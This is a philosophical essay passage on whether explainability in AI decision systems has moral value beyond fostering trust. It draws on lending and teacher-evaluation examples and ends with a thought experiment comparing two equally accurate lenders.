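In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) follow Korsgaard in holding that a moral duty binds both sides equally. The owner of a small business may demand that a bank judge her loan application on its merits. But if this is a real duty and not just her preference, she must accept that the bank employee could make the same demand if they changed places. Both must be able to imagine exchanging roles and to share reasons.

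According to Brand and Nannini, an AI system can do neither. It doesn't justify its actions by moral norms as people do, and it doesn't share the applicant's human vulnerability. The duty therefore stays with the employee. If she approves a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, she acts as an instrument of the system and can tell the applicant only that the AI recommended it. An explanation lets her consider the reasons and adopt them as her own or reject them.

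The employee could answer that she does have a reason, because the system has been right about 93% of applicants. Doctors give this kind of reason for prescribing lithium. But she would have to give every applicant the same reason, whatever they had written, so there would be little exchange between them.

Brand and Nannini say that explainable AI has "instrumental moral value" because it helps people to fulfil their duties to one another. That correctly describes the explanation the employee gets from the system, but it fits less well with what she then says to the applicant. If she has a duty to share her reasons, sharing them fulfils that duty rather than being a means to fulfilling it.

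Robinson makes a similar distinction. Some explanations matter because they are themselves a form of respect, or because they show that someone acted for the right reasons, and Robinson argues that AI can't supply these. If so, making the network easier to understand would not be enough, because a person would still have to answer for the decision.

### Explanation and control over one's life

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, as part of an effort to improve its schools, and used the results in deciding whom to fire. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, reports that the model was complex and proprietary, and that teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials who couldn't explain the measure could justify judging people by it.

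Vredenburgh compares such cases to Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero, Josef K., never learns what crime he is accused of. He can't obey the rules or contest the charge because nobody will tell him what they are. He lacks the means of "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests, adapt to the rules to reach one's goals, and hold people to account for mistakes and unfairness.

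Vredenburgh holds that an interest supports a right if the interest is weighty, widespread and under threat, and if the right is necessary to protect it and imposes only a tolerable burden. The argument applies to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. These include private firms that control something people need, as lenders may for home buyers.

Vredenburgh's argument is instrumental, but it treats explanations as a "necessary means" of self-advocacy rather than trust. A teacher who rightly trusted IMPACT would still want to know how to keep her job. "Necessary" here means that explanations protect the interest in self-advocacy better than the alternatives do, so a better alternative would defeat the argument. People also don't have to do all the understanding alone, because Vredenburgh proposes that experts give them free explanations of the rules and of what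 causes the results across a whole population.

Cordasco and Véliz object that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. They argue that meeting both requirements makes decisions less accurate when they are open-ended, meaning that the people making them have to discover the relevant criteria as they go. A company hiring its first designer may only learn what it is looking for by meeting candidates, and it might reject the best one if it had to commit in advance to criteria that anyone could check. The objection is weaker for a lender that can state its criteria beforehand. Where people are owed a full explanation, Cordasco and Véliz think the grounds are legality, fairness and trust, which puts trust back among the reasons for explaining. *No right to an explanation*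 goes further and argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists.

Buijsman reports Vaassen's argument that people need explanations to keep shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. Much of this value is also instrumental, since a loan applicant who knows what a lender looks for can plan. But if an adviser always told her the right step to take, such as paying £400 off her card, and never said why, she would reach her goal with the adviser having done much of the planning. If autonomy means directing your own life and not simply having it go as you wish, then understanding is part of autonomy. Buijsman argues that, for both self-advocacy and autonomy, it would matter whether people could steer towards the outcomes even if the outcomes were the same.

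Seth Lazar is concerned with power more than planning. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises his claim as a "publicity requirement" that people can widely know about governing power and challenge it if need be. Opaque computer systems may make this impossible. In a passage Buijsman quotes, Lazar writes that power has to meet standards of legitimacy to "protect and realise" liberty, equality and collective self-determination. Explanation is a means when it protects these values, but when it realises them it is part of self-government itself. The second claim is more distinctive because it holds even if the system produces the best possible results.

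Lazar's argument requires that the public be able to know how it is governed. Journalists, lawyers and campaigners can do much of the work of finding this out, so the argument does not give every refused applicant a claim to understand her own score. It also applies more naturally to a company whose scores decide almost everyone's access to credit than to one small lender with many competitors.

### Two lenders with the same results

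The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested testing whether a thing has value for its own sake by imagining it in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. We can't isolate understanding completely, because someone has to understand something, but we can imagine it without the benefits that usually come with it.

Two hypothetical lenders each receive applications from the same 1,000 people. One uses a rule that applicants can understand, and the other uses a network that nobody can understand. Both are right about the same 930 people and refuse the same 210. The same honest auditor has tested both, and applicants trust both equally and with equally good reason.

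To make the outcomes equal, we also have to assume more about the lender with the network. People who understand the rule can work out how to qualify next year, so this lender must send each refused applicant equally good advice. It must also find and correct as many mistakes as the other lender. These assumptions remove the instrumental benefits of understanding so that we can see whether it has any other value. A real opaque lender would have great difficulty meeting either requirement, so the example doesn't defend opaque systems.

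Some people seem to lose something when they deal with the network, and so have a reason to prefer the lender with the rule. They would have no such reason if understanding mattered only because it leads to well-placed trust and better outcomes.

| Person | What they lose because nobody can understand the network |
|---|---|
| An applicant who gets the loan | Very little, unless she is curious |
| An applicant who doesn't | The truth about why, and the chance to make her own plan instead of following advice |
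| The loan officer | Reasons that she can examine and then give as her own |
| Citizens | A way to argue about whether the lender considers the right things |
| A researcher who studies debt | Whatever the network has picked up about why people default |

The refused applicant's loss is the most important for the intrinsic case, and it could be a lack of understanding or the lack of an explanation from the lender. Two changes to the example separate these. In the first, the lender with the rule keeps it secret and ignores her letters, but a friend works it out and explains it to her. She now understands exactly why she was refused, but she may still feel, with some justice, that the lender treated her with contempt. In the second, the lender sends someone to explain the rule patiently and honestly, and she can't follow it. She can't complain of contempt, but she still doesn't know why she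 was refused.

Both losses seem real, so understanding and explanation each have some value that doesn't depend on trust. The lender's explanation is valuable as a way of treating applicants with respect, and sending them pages of network weights that it knows they can't read doesn't do that. Making applicants feel respected isn't enough either, since a lender that sends empty explanations for that purpose isn't respecting them. The value of understanding itself is smaller and depends more on the person. Some of the 210 would badly want to know why, while others would throw the letter away and apply elsewhere.

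Comparing two equally accurate systems can show that understanding has some value of its own, but not how much. Suppose that, out of 1,000 loan applicants, a rule people can understand were right about 900 and a neural network about 930. Choosing the rule would mean 30 more mistaken decisions, and the people harmed would not always be the ones who wanted an explanation. That might be acceptable for small loans with a chance to appeal. For cancer diagnosis, very few patients would accept 30 more wrong diagnoses per thousand in order to understand how the hospital reached its conclusions.
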